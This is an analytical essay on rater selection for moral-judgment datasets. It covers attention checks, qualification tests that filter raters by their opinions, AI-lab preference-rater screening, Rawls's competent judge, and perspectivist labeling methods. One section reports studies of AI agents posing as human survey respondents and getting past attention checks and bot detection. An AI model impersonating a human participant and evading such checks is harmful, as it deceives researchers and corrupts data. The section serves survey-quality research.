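Filtering by response time requires no extra questions. Rettig and Blom (2024) consider very fast answers a good sign of inattention, but note that researchers have struggled to settle on a cut-off. A quick reader and a skimmer may both spend eight seconds on a short story. Careless people also don't always answer quickly. In *Hey, guess what* (2026), a study of how people infer what is typical, eight of the nine people who failed the attention checks had taken a normal amount of time.

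Finally, researchers can place items with a known answer among the real ones. *Hey, guess what* mixed six checks with about 24 real questions, after an informal pilot to make sure that anyone paying attention could answer the checks. *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (2025), in which people judged where someone was looking, used seven of its simplest cases as checks. Participants who got all seven right also answered about 99.3 percent of the equally easy ordinary questions correctly. Known-answer items are hard to spot and test how well people do the actual task, but they can only be used if some of the task's items have a correct answer.

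### When a check tests opinion

The attention check "Select 'wrong' here" tests whether a rater is reading. "Torturing a pet for fun is wrong", with "agree" as the required answer, also tests whether the rater holds a moral view. Nearly everyone holds that view, so the item will usually work, but an error theorist, who thinks that all moral claims are false, would fail it by answering honestly.

Such an item is more useful when sincere dissent is rare. Suppose 15 percent of raters are careless and choose between the two options at random, so 7.5 percent of the pool fails through carelessness. If 1 percent of the careful raters sincerely hold the rejected view, they add another 0.85 percent, and about nine in ten failures are careless. If 10 percent of the careful raters hold it, they add 8.5 percent, and most failures are sincere. Adding a second question on the same subject would raise the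 share of sincere raters among those who fail both, because half of the careless raters who failed the first would pass the second by chance, while the dissenters would fail both.

Dataset makers usually have to guess how rare a view is, and they can guess badly. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries about eternal punishment. They counted participants as "consistent and concerning" if they met three conditions: agreeing that if hell did not exist, people should create it to punish all evil people forever; choosing "Forever" as the time that the most evil people should suffer; and saying that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever. Between 11 and 14 percent of participants in the United States, Britain and Pakistan met all three conditions, as did 19 to 25 percent in China, Turkey and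 Saudi Arabia.

These figures cover only the 1,084 people who met the inclusion criteria. Participants had to pass two attention checks, report that they had answered honestly and give a plausible age. Althaus and colleagues also excluded anyone who gave contradictory answers, meaning that their percentages for people who deserve extremely happy lives and people who deserve unbearable pain forever totaled more than 110. Weaker and stricter criteria produced similar results, though the 748 people in one stricter sample were somewhat less retributive. The share of "consistent and concerning" participants stayed about the same even with no exclusions.

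Part of this stability comes from how the researchers combined the questions. Someone clicking at random would agree with the statement about hell three times in seven, choose "Forever" one time in eleven, and nearly always name a proportion of at least 1 percent. They would meet all three conditions only about 4 percent of the time, so random clicking cannot account for the result. Answers to single questions were much less stable. Before exclusions, a quarter of the Chinese participants said that at least 58 percent of people deserve unbearable pain forever. After exclusions, that cutoff fell to 10 percent.

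The result doesn't prove that participants meant what they said, and Althaus and colleagues suspect that some read too quickly and used the statement to express disapproval of evil. In Pakistan, 51 percent agreed with it, but only 10.5 percent met all three conditions, and only 13 percent of the original sample there had met the inclusion criteria. Still, across the six countries, more than half of the participants who passed the filters said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever. An attention check that treated "nobody deserves this" as the obvious answer would have removed them, though they had passed every other check.

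The 110 percent rule is a better model for moral datasets because it tests whether two answers are compatible without requiring a particular answer to either question. It would also exclude someone who met all three conditions without reading by always choosing the last option, because that person's two proportions would add up to 200 percent.

### Careful people who fail

In 2014, Adam Berinsky, Michele Margolis and Michael Sances published an influential study of attention checks, which they call screeners. They put four instructed-answer questions into an online survey. One asked for the respondent's favorite color but told everyone to select red and green. Nakamura and Imai reanalyzed the data in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026). Between 69 and 81 percent of people passed each screener, and the correlations between screeners were only 0.41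 to 0.47. If people's attention had stayed constant and every screener had measured it perfectly, the same people would have passed all four and the correlations would have been 1.

Some people understand the instruction and refuse to follow it. In *The Issue of Noncompliance in Attention Check Questions*, Silber reports that 61 percent of those who failed an instructed answer seem to have done so deliberately. Some respondents found such checks controlling or annoying, and more people passed when the researchers gave an understandable reason for them. Refusal might be a particular problem when the instruction is attached to a real opinion question. For example, a check in *Comparing Types of Attentiveness Measures* (Lundmark, Silber and colleagues, 2023) tells people to answer "Strongly disagree" to a statement whatever they think of it. A conscientious rater may dislike recording a false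 moral opinion. Asking for a neutral option can avoid this, such as "I have a question", which *Foreign influencer operations* uses in another of its checks.

Nakamura and Imai show that three imperfect checks are enough to estimate what share of people were paying attention. Their method assumes that failing one check does not make failing another more likely among people who are equally attentive and alike in characteristics such as age. It resembles the way Romney and colleagues inferred three informants' competence from their agreement with one another.

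Nakamura and Imai applied the method to an experiment in which people read ten tips for spotting false news and then answered three comprehension questions. About 82 percent answered each question correctly on the first attempt, but only 65.6 percent got all three right. They estimate that 83.6 percent had understood the tips. If so, at least 18 of every 100 participants understood the tips but missed a question, and a rule requiring three correct answers would have excluded them. The independence assumption is doubtful for people who read the survey's language poorly, because that difficulty could make them fail every check.

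Passing doesn't guarantee attention either. In the 2014 study, respondents read about a proposed Ku Klux Klan rally in an article that emphasized either public safety or free speech. The safety version reduced support for allowing the rally by 35.9 percentage points among all respondents and by 39.7 among those who passed all four screeners. Nakamura and Imai estimate a reduction of 47.9 points among people who were actually attentive. With 376 respondents, the margins of error overlap, so the differences are only suggestive, but they fit the idea that some people who passed had not read the article properly.

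*The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026), a study of reasoning about morally charged decisions, kept all eight people who failed an attention check, which told them to choose a specific answer in a personality questionnaire. The researchers had read what these people wrote elsewhere in the study and found it relevant and substantial. They recorded each person's check result as a variable that later analyses could take into account. A moral dataset could similarly publish check results next to the labels, so that users could choose their own exclusion rule.

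### Who fails

Failure rates depend heavily on how hard the check is and what counts as passing. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a multi-country survey, used a demanding check in which people had to read a long question to find out which options to select.

| Check | Share who failed |
|---|---|
| Long question with instructed options, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* | About 39% |
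| Each of the four screeners from 2014, as reported by Nakamura and Imai | 19–31% |
| Six checks mixed with real questions, *Hey, guess what* | About 3% |
| At least two of three checks correct, *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* | 0.6% |

The last study removed 12 of 2,171 people and kept 38 who had missed one check. Requiring people to pass all three checks would have removed 50, about four times as many. The four surveys also recruited different people, so the difficulty of the checks is not the only reason for the spread.

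Some groups fail attention checks more often than others. Berinsky and his co-authors found that passing was associated with traits such as age, education and race, and warned that results from people who pass may not generalize to everyone. In 2019, R. Michael Alvarez and co-authors reported that inattention was more common among younger and less educated people. Their data came from 2,725 adults in California, and *Learning to Pay Attention* (2026) reuses it.

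Pass rates in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* also varied by country. The most extreme case is Pakistan's 13 percent inclusion rate, but that rate reflects several criteria besides attention checks. The punishment survey's Pakistani participants also came through a different recruitment company from most of its British and American ones, so the figure is weak evidence about Pakistanis in general.

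Limited English is another cause of failed checks. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Litman, who found that many apparent bots were people abroad who spoke little or no English and wanted the payment. Excluding these people from an English dataset is reasonable because they can't judge items they can't read. But an awkwardly worded trick question would also exclude careful raters whose English is good enough for the real items.

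All of these comparisons mix careless people with careful people who failed by mistake. Removing young raters who fail deletes careless labels if they rushed, but sincere judgments if the wording confused them. In the first case, the dataset's makers can recruit other young people who answer carefully. Nakamura and Imai's method could in principle separate the two groups, because it allows a check's accuracy to vary with respondents' characteristics. It would need data from people who failed, but *Learning to Pay Attention* notes that most published datasets include only the respondents who remain after cleaning.

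### What checks cost a minority

An invented example shows how much unequal failure rates matter. A dataset has 1,000 raters, 150 of them careless. Of the 850 careful raters, 170 (20 percent) belong to a minority that disagrees with the majority on half the items. An instructed-answer check catches 80 percent of careless raters, but it also fails 5 percent of careful majority raters and 12 percent of careful minority raters, perhaps because more of the minority raters speak English as a second language.

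The check removes 120 careless raters, 34 careful majority raters and about 20 careful minority raters. That leaves 646 majority raters and about 150 minority raters, so the minority's share of careful raters falls from 20 to 18.8 percent. If raters must pass two independent checks, the share falls to 17.7 percent.

| Rule | Careless raters left | Minority share of careful raters | Minority answer's share of labels on a divided item |
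|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 150 | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Pass one check | 30 | 18.8% | 19.9% |
| Pass both of two checks | 6 | 17.7% | 17.9% |
| Pass at least two of three checks | 16 | 19.5% | 20.0% |
| Match the majority label on at least 75% of items | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The last column assumes that careless raters choose between two answers at random. Without a filter, their labels make the minority view look more common than it is. One check removes most of this error. A second check removes 24 more careless raters but also about 50 more careful ones, so it does more harm than good by this measure. Requiring raters to pass two of three checks does better than a single check in every column, because it allows one mistake but still requires a careless rater to pass two checks by chance. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* used this rule.

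An agreement filter can remove far more minority raters. They match the majority label on only half the items, so a 75 percent cut-off removes all 170 of them, as it removed every B rater in the eleven-rater example. A single attention check would have to fail about 58 percent of careful minority raters to halve the minority's share. A check that tested the disputed opinion itself could easily fail that many.

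The loss from ordinary checks is still worth avoiding. Replacing people who fail, as *Hey, guess what* did, would keep the pool at full size but would not restore the minority's share, since the replacements face the same check. The effect of repeated checks also depends on the independence assumption. If the same minority raters struggle with the wording every time, the second check removes fewer additional people, but even the two-of-three rule would still exclude those raters.

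Careless answers do less damage in studies that compare average preferences across randomly varied options, because random answers tend to weaken the differences without changing their direction. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a study of this kind, repeated its analysis with only the 8,631 people who had passed the attention screening and found essentially the same preferences, slightly stronger. The researchers conclude that inattention mostly added noise. Random answers do more damage in a moral dataset that publishes the tally for each item, because every one becomes part of the recorded disagreement.

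### Answers written by AI

Language models have undermined the assumption behind attention checks, that reading the question takes human effort. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that completed surveys on its own and passed 99.8 percent of standard attention checks. The agent also got past logic puzzles and questions designed to expose nonhuman respondents.

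Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, accept that AI poses challenges but argue that Westwood and others conflate three situations. In the first, a person uses a chatbot to help with answers, usually written ones. In the second, which they say is what Westwood demonstrated, an agent completes a survey after someone gives it the link. In the third, an agent runs its own account on a survey platform over a long period without human help. They argue that the third is much harder because platforms such as Prolific and CloudResearch keep lasting identities for participants, track behavior across surveys, verify devices and look for unusual patterns across accounts. They also object that Westwood withheld the code, which prevents others from testing the claims.

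This is a fair distinction, but the platforms' defenses are hard to check from outside. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected the reply in May 2026.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes another study that Prolific funded, which gives the best available estimate of how often AI agents answer surveys. Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16 percent of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk, the source of raters for many moral datasets. In an earlier test, the tool flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people.

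Those 125 surveys came from only five AI systems, so the tool could miss an agent that someone has designed to evade it. Westwood points out that Prolific has a financial interest and that outside researchers cannot examine the tool. The low figure is therefore evidence that AI agents were uncommon on most platforms at the time, but it is weak evidence about the most capable agents. Andrew Gordon, the Prolific researcher who led the study, thinks the situation could change quickly.

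Gordon and colleagues think the flagged responses on Mechanical Turk came mostly from old-fashioned scripts, because the responses were poor. When they had three chatbots take the survey, the chatbots did better than people on nearly all the quality measures. Quality filters would therefore tend to remove scripts and keep chatbots. When Skorski and Landowska scored language models with a competence model, the language models ranked in the top quarter of raters, so agreement scores might even favor chatbots over people.

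Scripts and chatbots would also distort moral data in opposite directions. Suppose 30 percent of people reject the majority's verdict on an item, and 16 percent of its labels do not come from people. If scripts produce those labels at random, recorded dissent rises to about 33 percent. If a chatbot produces them and always gives the majority's verdict, dissent falls to about 25 percent, and no attention check would reveal the change.

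Chatbots also make it less useful to ask raters for written reasons. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, studied participants who use language models to answer open-ended questions and linked the practice to answers becoming more alike.

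## Qualification tests and the choice of raters

Dataset makers use qualification tests to decide whose labels can enter the dataset, whereas attention checks apply to people who are already rating. Some qualification tests measure whether candidates understand the task, and others measure whether they judge cases as the makers do. Many makers also require credentials or a record of approved work. Testing for agreement with the makers selects raters directly for their moral opinions, and requiring credentials or past approval can do so indirectly.

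### What dataset makers ask of candidates

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collected 292,000 rules of thumb, which are short verdicts on an action, such as "It's rude to run the blender at 5am." Candidates took a paid quiz on the writing guidelines and wrote sample rules for the researchers to read. Those who passed entered a trial stage, in which the researchers reviewed every rule. After that, the researchers only spot-checked their work.

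The guidelines are mostly about form. In one situation, a woman told her husband not to buy his dream boat. Forbes and colleagues reject "Boats are expensive" because it contains no judgment. They accept both "It's mean to squash someone's dreams" and "People should be open to discussing big purchases with their spouses", although these favor different sides. Candidates with either view can therefore pass, so the quiz tests understanding. The manual review leaves more room for opinion, since reviewers also decide whether a rule is too vague or too specific.

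The project had 137 workers, or one for about every 2,100 rules, so each person's outlook could have a large influence. Eighty-nine percent were white, about ten people were Black, and 94 percent had spent at least ten years in the United States. The figures don't show who applied, so the quiz may not have caused this imbalance. When 50 workers each labeled the same 400 rules, women, city dwellers and people in Democratic-voting states tended to expect wider agreement with the judgments, though the differences were small.

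*The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu et al., 2022) used the same format to describe the moral assumptions in chatbot replies. Candidates had to answer six of seven questions correctly. In six of the questions, they identified the moral foundation a rule expresses, and in the other, they chose the proper rule of thumb from four sentences. The answer key assigns "Lying is wrong" to loyalty, and a rule against sharing medical information without permission to authority. Both answers follow from the project's definitions, which list lying under betrayal and privacy under authority. A candidate can learn these definitions without agreeing with either rule.

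But someone who thinks of leaked medical records as a harm and of lying as unfair would lose two points and fail. The classification was not obvious to other people either. Ziems and colleagues measured human performance on it and found scores ranging from 31 out of 100 for sanctity to 57 for care. Candidates who passed then entered a trial stage, in which one of the researchers checked every submission until the candidate had completed at least four in a row correctly.

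Ziems and colleagues also recorded the political leanings of their 186 raters and gave them a moral questionnaire. A quarter leaned conservative, and most were liberal. Few moral datasets give users this information, though the figures here cover only the people who qualified as raters.

*EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested raters' judgment more clearly. It is a benchmark of whether AI models can choose the most appropriate next action in a video. The researchers screened 350 people and passed 33 percent. They wanted raters who followed instructions, understood the terminology and could also "identify best actions and justifications". In one scene, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, and the correct choice is to reach dry ground before helping. A candidate who would step straight in may understand the scene but care more about helping than about safety.

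All 90 people who did the main task lived in the United States. After the screening, two of them had to agree on each answer. Rezaei and colleagues report that people score 92.4 percent on the benchmark and the best model scores 53.7 percent. Both figures measure agreement with raters who were chosen partly because they already gave the expected kind of answer.

*D2VBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday value dilemmas, sets stricter requirements. Annotators need a master's degree, "no obvious value biases" and at least 85 out of 100 on a theory exam. They must also label 50 samples with a kappa above 0.75 against a gold standard, and they take a similar test after training. In the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, only the raters who applied detailed rules agreed with one another that closely. The tasks differ, but a threshold of 0.75 seems to suit raters applying a shared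 rule rather than raters forming their own views about a dilemma.

*MM-SCALE* relied more on raters' past work. It required an approval rate above 95 percent and more than 1,000 completed tasks. Raters also had to show that they understood the rating scale and could say whether their judgment came from the image, the text or both. Such approval rules are common outside moral research. *SimulatorArena* (2025), which studies conversations with AI assistants, required an approval rate of 98 percent.

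An approval rate may not be neutral, because it can carry over filters that other clients applied earlier. Suppose a tenth of Ana's past tasks came from clients who reject labels that differ from the majority's, and she differed on half of those tasks. Even if every other client had accepted all her work, her approval rate would be 95 percent, just below the cut-off.

In *EALM*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023) selected raters by credential, recruiting 25 native-level English speakers who had taken ethics courses. The courses may have made the raters more familiar with moral arguments, but having taken one doesn't show that a person judges well.

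| Dataset | Test of understanding | Test of judgment | Credentials or past approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbes and colleagues | Quiz on guidelines, trial stage | Only through reviewers' discretion | None reported |
| Ziems and colleagues | 6 of 7 questions, trial stage | Partly, through disputable classifications | None reported |
| Rezaei and colleagues | Instructions and terminology | Identifying the best action | None reported |
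| *MM-SCALE* | Rating scale and source of judgment | None reported | Over 95% approval, over 1,000 tasks |
| *D2VBench* | Theory exam, 85 of 100 | Kappa above 0.75 with a gold standard | Master's degree |
| Yu and colleagues | None reported | None reported | Ethics courses |

### How an answer key selects opinions

A qualification test of judgment needs an answer key. If the key includes disputed moral questions, candidates who share the views of the person who wrote it will pass more often, which skews the pool of raters toward those views before labeling begins.

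Suppose 70 percent of candidates think it is wrong to read a partner's messages (view A) and 30 percent do not (view B). The test has seven questions and a pass mark of six. All the candidates are careful and match the answer key 95 percent of the time on ordinary questions. The test's author holds view A, so candidates with view B match the key on privacy questions only by mistake, 5 percent of the time.

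| Privacy questions in the test | A candidates who pass | B candidates who pass | View B's share of the rater pool | Chance that the message-reading item passes a four-of-five rule as "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 96% | 30% | 53% |
| 1 | 96% | 75% | 25% | 63% |
| 2 | 96% | 8% | 3% | 99% |

Raters can get one question wrong and still pass, so one disputed question does limited damage, but two exclude nearly everyone who holds view B. Whoever wrote the test may not have intended this and may have included the privacy questions because they seemed easy.

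The finished dataset would not show that the test had excluded people who disagreed with its author. The remaining raters would agree with one another, their competence scores would be high, and the factor test that Romney and colleagues used would indicate a single shared set of answers. A population that really was almost unanimous about privacy would produce the same labels. With an agreement filter, the dataset's makers can at least publish the labels they removed, but candidates rejected by a qualification test never labeled the dataset. Demographic records help little, since a pool can have the right mix of ages and nationalities and still contain only people who think like the test's author.

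Dataset makers can find this out by keeping the answers of people who failed the qualification test, or by letting a random sample of those people rate anyway. Few do either, but OpenAI came close with the raters for one of its early models.

### Preference raters at AI laboratories

AI laboratories pay preference raters to compare a model's answers and say which is better, then train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. Early projects used the researchers' own preferences as the standard. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers gave a labeling company about 100 comparisons of their own, though they noted that the task had no unambiguous ground truth. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73 percent. Excluding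 the workers with lower agreement did not help.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI screened raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, partly by their agreement with its researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked a model's answers by quality, and the researchers compared the results with their own. The researchers also graded candidates' replies to sensitive prompts and asked which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. They made the final choice subjectively, using soft cut-offs of 75 percent agreement and a writing score of 6 out of 7. To meet the agreement cut-off, a candidate had to match the researchers at least as often as they matched one another, assuming that they agreed about as often on these tasks as they had on summaries.

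OpenAI also hired a comparison group from the same suppliers without screening them. These raters agreed with one another 77.3 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent for the screened group, and both groups strongly preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3. The screening therefore doesn't seem to have raised agreement or changed broad preferences. But only about 1 percent of the prompts used to train the model of raters' preferences asked for a moral judgment, so the two groups could have similar preferences overall and still disagree about moral questions such as euthanasia.

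The nationalities of the screened labelers are also a poor guide to how they were selected. OpenAI chose them partly because they judged sensitive material as its own researchers did, yet of the 19 who answered a survey, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American.

According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic's 2022 research selected workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. Anthropic did not filter them by agreement, though it did ban a few whose work was very poor.

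Whether a test of agreement makes sense depends on why a developer wants raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three purposes: to extend the developer's own judgment, to gather evidence about what is right, and to give raters authority to decide. A developer who only wants more people to apply a policy has good reason to test for agreement with it. If raters are meant to provide independent evidence, choosing those who already agree makes their agreement much weaker evidence. If they are meant to decide on behalf of the public, the test is like screening voters by how they plan to vote.

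There is little public evidence about recent practice. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, reports that Meta tested how well labelers for Llama 2, its 2023 model, aligned with its quality criteria and its guidelines on sensitive topics. It is unclear whether the test applied to preference raters or only to people who wrote example answers. Meta did not report the labelers' demographics, and the survey found no related information in Meta's follow-up work.

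*PLLuM* (2025), which presents a family of Polish language models, describes a preference project that began in September 2024. Outside candidates completed a qualification task, all annotators went through a calibration phase, and only those whose agreement with expert labels met the project's thresholds could continue. The paper describes this process as the foundation for high agreement between annotators. Selecting and calibrating annotators this way would raise agreement whether or not the experts' preferences were good.

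### Rawls on competent judges

The philosopher John Rawls faced a similar circularity in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He proposed to study the judgments of competent people to find principles that would settle conflicts of interest fairly, so he had to say who was competent without assuming those principles.

His competent judge has four characteristics:

- At least normal intelligence, with no requirement of brilliance.
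- The everyday knowledge of an average intelligent person, along with the facts of the case.
- Reasonableness, which means following evidence, looking for reasons on both sides, being willing to reconsider and making allowance for one's own prejudices.
- Sympathetic knowledge of the interests at stake, gained from experience or, failing that, from imagination.

None of Rawls's criteria for a competent judge refers to the conclusions the person reaches. Rawls wanted the agreement of competent judges to be a reason to accept a principle, and this would be circular if accepting the principle were what made them competent. A test of judgment has the same flaw when its makers later cite their raters' agreement as support for the answers in the key. Rawls also thought that ideologies characteristically define competence by race, class or group membership.

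Ana counts as a better rater by this account than by any agreement score. Her former husband's affair gave her direct experience of an interest that other raters have to imagine. It could also have prejudiced her, but Rawls allows judges to have biases as long as they know them and correct for them.

Competent people can still judge badly when frightened or rushed, so Rawls adds seven conditions for a "considered" judgment, few of which ordinary crowdsourcing meets.

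| Condition on the judgment | Usual crowdsourced rating |
|---|---|
| The judge suffers no consequences for deciding either way | Fails if disagreement can cost raters pay or work |
| The judge does not stand to gain from the decision | Mostly met |
| The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one | Invented scenarios fail, forum posts come closer |
| The judge has looked into the facts and everyone concerned has had a hearing | Fails, since raters usually see a short text |
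| The judge feels certain | Unknown unless the makers ask |
| Competent judges decide similar cases the same way at other times and places | Requires repeated labels and several populations |
| The judge does not consciously apply ethical principles | Met by "Is this wrong?", but not by questions that name a theory |

Yu and colleagues' dataset fails the last condition by design. Its raters judged each scenario using descriptions of five ethical concepts, including utilitarianism and duty-based ethics. Their answers may be useful for teaching a model what those theories imply, but they aren't evidence for the theories, because the raters were already applying them.

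### A test that ignores the verdict

A qualification test could come reasonably close to Rawls's requirements for the person judging, even if the rating task doesn't meet his conditions for the judgment itself. Comprehension questions test whether candidates understand the facts of a case. The test could cover his other requirements by asking candidates to read a contested story, explain what each person in it stands to lose, give the best reason on each side, and name a fact that would change their mind. Graders would see these answers but not the candidate's verdict.

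For the message-reading story, a good answer would mention both the partner's interest in keeping his correspondence private and the woman's interest in knowing whether he is deceiving her. Ana and a rater who condemns the woman could write nearly the same answer and both pass. Ben would fail unless he had a chatbot write his answers. Grading would take time, and graders may reward fluent writing, although Rawls asks only for normal intelligence. The nearest documented practice is Anthropic's selection by quality of conversation, which also favors articulate people.

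A more basic objection is that Rawls's conditions are not morally neutral either. His reasonable judge uses evidence to decide what to believe and is always willing to reconsider. Someone who takes moral guidance from scripture may treat certain questions as closed and regard this as faithfulness, not as a failure of reason. Rawls allows people to hold religious beliefs without evidence, as long as they don't act on them in ways that substantially interfere with others, but his description of a competent judge still seems to count against such a person.

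The requirement of sympathy is also debatable. Rawls wants judges to give every interest the care they would give their own, which is close to a theory of impartial justice. Someone who thinks loyalty to family should come first may understand a stranger's interests perfectly and still refuse to weigh them equally. Among Ziems and colleagues' raters, liberals put care and fairness above the other foundations, while conservatives valued the foundations more evenly. A test that covers only whose interests are at stake might therefore suit liberal candidates better, though this is a guess.

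The stability condition brings back a consensus filter, because Rawls does not count a judgment as considered if competent judges disagree about the case. If competent people are divided about reading a partner's messages, neither Ana's answer nor the majority's is a considered judgment. A majority label would still record the majority's answer as correct.

Rawls anticipates this objection and says he did not choose the characteristics arbitrarily. Intelligence, knowledge and an open mind help people in any inquiry, and he thinks people everywhere can have them. This is a fair defense of most of the list, but it is weaker for the requirement to weigh all interests equally. Unlike an answer key, even a somewhat biased account of competence does not fix the verdict on each item.

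Dataset makers could also measure the remaining bias. They could ask candidates for unscored verdicts on several contested items before the test, then compare pass rates between the opposing sides. If one side failed more often, the makers would need to read its failed answers to see whether those candidates had reasoned carelessly or the graders had marked them down for their values.

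## Datasets and models that keep disagreement

Even an unbiased qualification test would admit careful raters who disagree, so dataset makers still have to decide what to do with conflicting labels. Perspectivism is the view that they should keep and model differing labels on subjective items instead of merging them into one answer.

### Weak and strong perspectivism

Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, distinguish weak from strong perspectivism. Weak perspectivists collect several labels for each item, because a single judgment may be wrong or too limited, and then reduce them to one, for example by a weighted vote. Strong perspectivists keep all the labels while training and testing the model. Even taking the majority label from five raters counts as weak perspectivism. From here on, perspectivism means the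 strong version.

*Designing NLP Systems That Adapt to Diverse Worldviews* (2024) adds a "radical" version, in which researchers train a separate model for each rater. This requires a record of who gave each label, which few datasets have.

*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) defines weak and strong perspectivists by their beliefs about truth. Weak perspectivists assume that a correct answer exists and that some raters come closer to it, while strong perspectivists hold that several valid answers coexist and that correctness is relative to a group. A moral realist who keeps every label to study where people go wrong is a strong perspectivist in procedure but not in belief. The difference matters for racist judgments, because only the strong perspectivist belief, and not the practice of keeping every label, implies that such a judgment could be correct for the people who share it.

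### Three premises and their objections

The argument for keeping disagreement has three premises: some differing labels are not errors, merging labels hides who holds which view, and a model's users include the people whose views disappear.

*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) provides good evidence that disagreement between annotators is not always error. Bazaid and Zubiaga collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect labeled its comments as sexist or not. All nine raters labeled at least 95 percent of the clear test comments correctly, and on average they repeated their own earlier label 93.4 percent of the time. Yet raters labeling the same comments disagreed on 34 percent of them. One Moroccan rater labeled 33 percent of comments sexist, while another labeled 55 percent sexist.

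Slips can't explain most of this disagreement. Raters contradicted themselves on 6.6 percent of repeated comments, which, by the formula Gordon and colleagues use, means that each rater slips on about 3.4 percent of comments. If the three raters otherwise always agreed, slips at that rate would split them on only about 10 percent of comments. The estimate is rough because it rests on 96 repeated comments and slips are probably more common on borderline ones.

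A sincere label may still be wrong, as a moral realist can object, but the premise requires only that a second reading would not change the label.

A comment from D3CODE, a dataset of offensiveness ratings from 21 countries, illustrates the claim about merging. The commenter complains about transgender athletes and blames feminism. Majorities in four of the dataset's eight world regions, including North America, found the comment offensive, but majorities in the other four, including Western Europe, did not. A majority label from North America or Western Europe alone would not show that the other region disagreed. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* also cites research from 2021 in which merged labels disproportionately matched the judgments of white raters.

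Recording who holds a view can expose people's religion or sexuality, and small groups may have to do extra rating work without getting a better product. Traits such as gender and education often predict labels poorly anyway. Giving each rater a random identifier avoids some of these problems. Researchers can then see, for example, that the same three people dissent on every privacy item without learning anything else about them, but they can't tell whom those people might represent.

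The claim about users is the weakest. Raters are not a sample of users, and a 2016 survey found that Mechanical Turk workers in the United States were younger and more often white than the general public. If 30 percent of raters excuse the woman who read her partner's messages, the share among users could be 10 percent or 60 percent. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* also points out that people are not equally well informed about every item and are not equally affected by a model's decisions. The argument is therefore a better reason to keep a record of every label than to give every label equal influence.

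### From individual labels to soft labels

The simplest perspectivist method is to publish one row for each label, with the item, the rater's identifier and the answer. Anyone can then compute a majority label, apply a filter or leave the data alone. Basile and colleagues also recommend reporting how many raters took part, what they earned and which data the dataset's makers discarded, and asking raters how confident they were. If the makers publish only the share of raters who gave each answer, nobody can later remove the answers of a careless rater such as Ben.

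Those shares are soft labels, and researchers can use them directly as training targets. The usual training objective is cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ p(l) log q(l)

where p(l) is the share of raters who gave label l and q(l) is the probability the model gives it. For the message-reading item, seven of ten raters answered "wrong", so the loss is −[0.7 log q + 0.3 log(1 − q)], where q is the model's probability for "wrong". The majority label replaces 0.7 with 1 and 0.3 with 0, which leaves −log q.

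| Model's probability for "wrong" | Loss with the soft label | Loss with the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.01 |

With the soft label, the loss is lowest when the model predicts 0.7. In a standard classifier, each training step changes the score for "wrong" in proportion to the gap between the target and the prediction, so the item stops changing the score once the prediction reaches 0.7. With the majority label, the target is 1, which the prediction never quite reaches, so training keeps pushing it higher.

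Copying the item ten times, with seven copies labeled "wrong" and three "not wrong", gives the same average loss. Basile and colleagues call this the easiest option because it works with ordinary training software. But it gives more weight to items with more labels unless researchers correct for that.

Bazaid and Zubiaga compared majority and soft labels by training the same language model on each. They scored predictions of the majority label with macro-F1, which gives the two classes equal weight and has a maximum of 1. One of their models, trained on all three dialects, scored 0.759 with majority labels and 0.773 with soft labels. The average gap between the predicted and actual share of "sexist" labels fell from about 26 to 24 percentage points.

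Soft labels brought predictions closer to the raters' judgments on comments that divided them, but further away on unanimous ones. The models still could not reliably identify which comments were contested. A plausible explanation is that their predictions became less certain on all comments, which would help on average without much improving their ability to predict what people disagree on.

Soft labels also don't record who dissented. In the invented pool of eleven raters, the labels would be the same if a different three people had dissented on each divided item.

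### One output per rater

To keep that information, a model can predict each rater's answer separately. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran published the best-known design of this kind in 2022. It works as follows:

1. A shared network turns the text x into a list of numbers h(x).
2. Each rater j has a small output layer of their own, which turns h(x) into probabilities qⱼ for that rater's possible labels.
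3. For each training item, the loss is −Σ log qⱼ(yⱼ), where yⱼ is rater j's actual label and the sum covers only the raters who judged the item.
4. Each item therefore updates the shared network and those raters' output layers, and leaves the other layers alone.
5. For a new text, the model predicts every rater's label. Researchers can report all the predictions, average them or take a majority.

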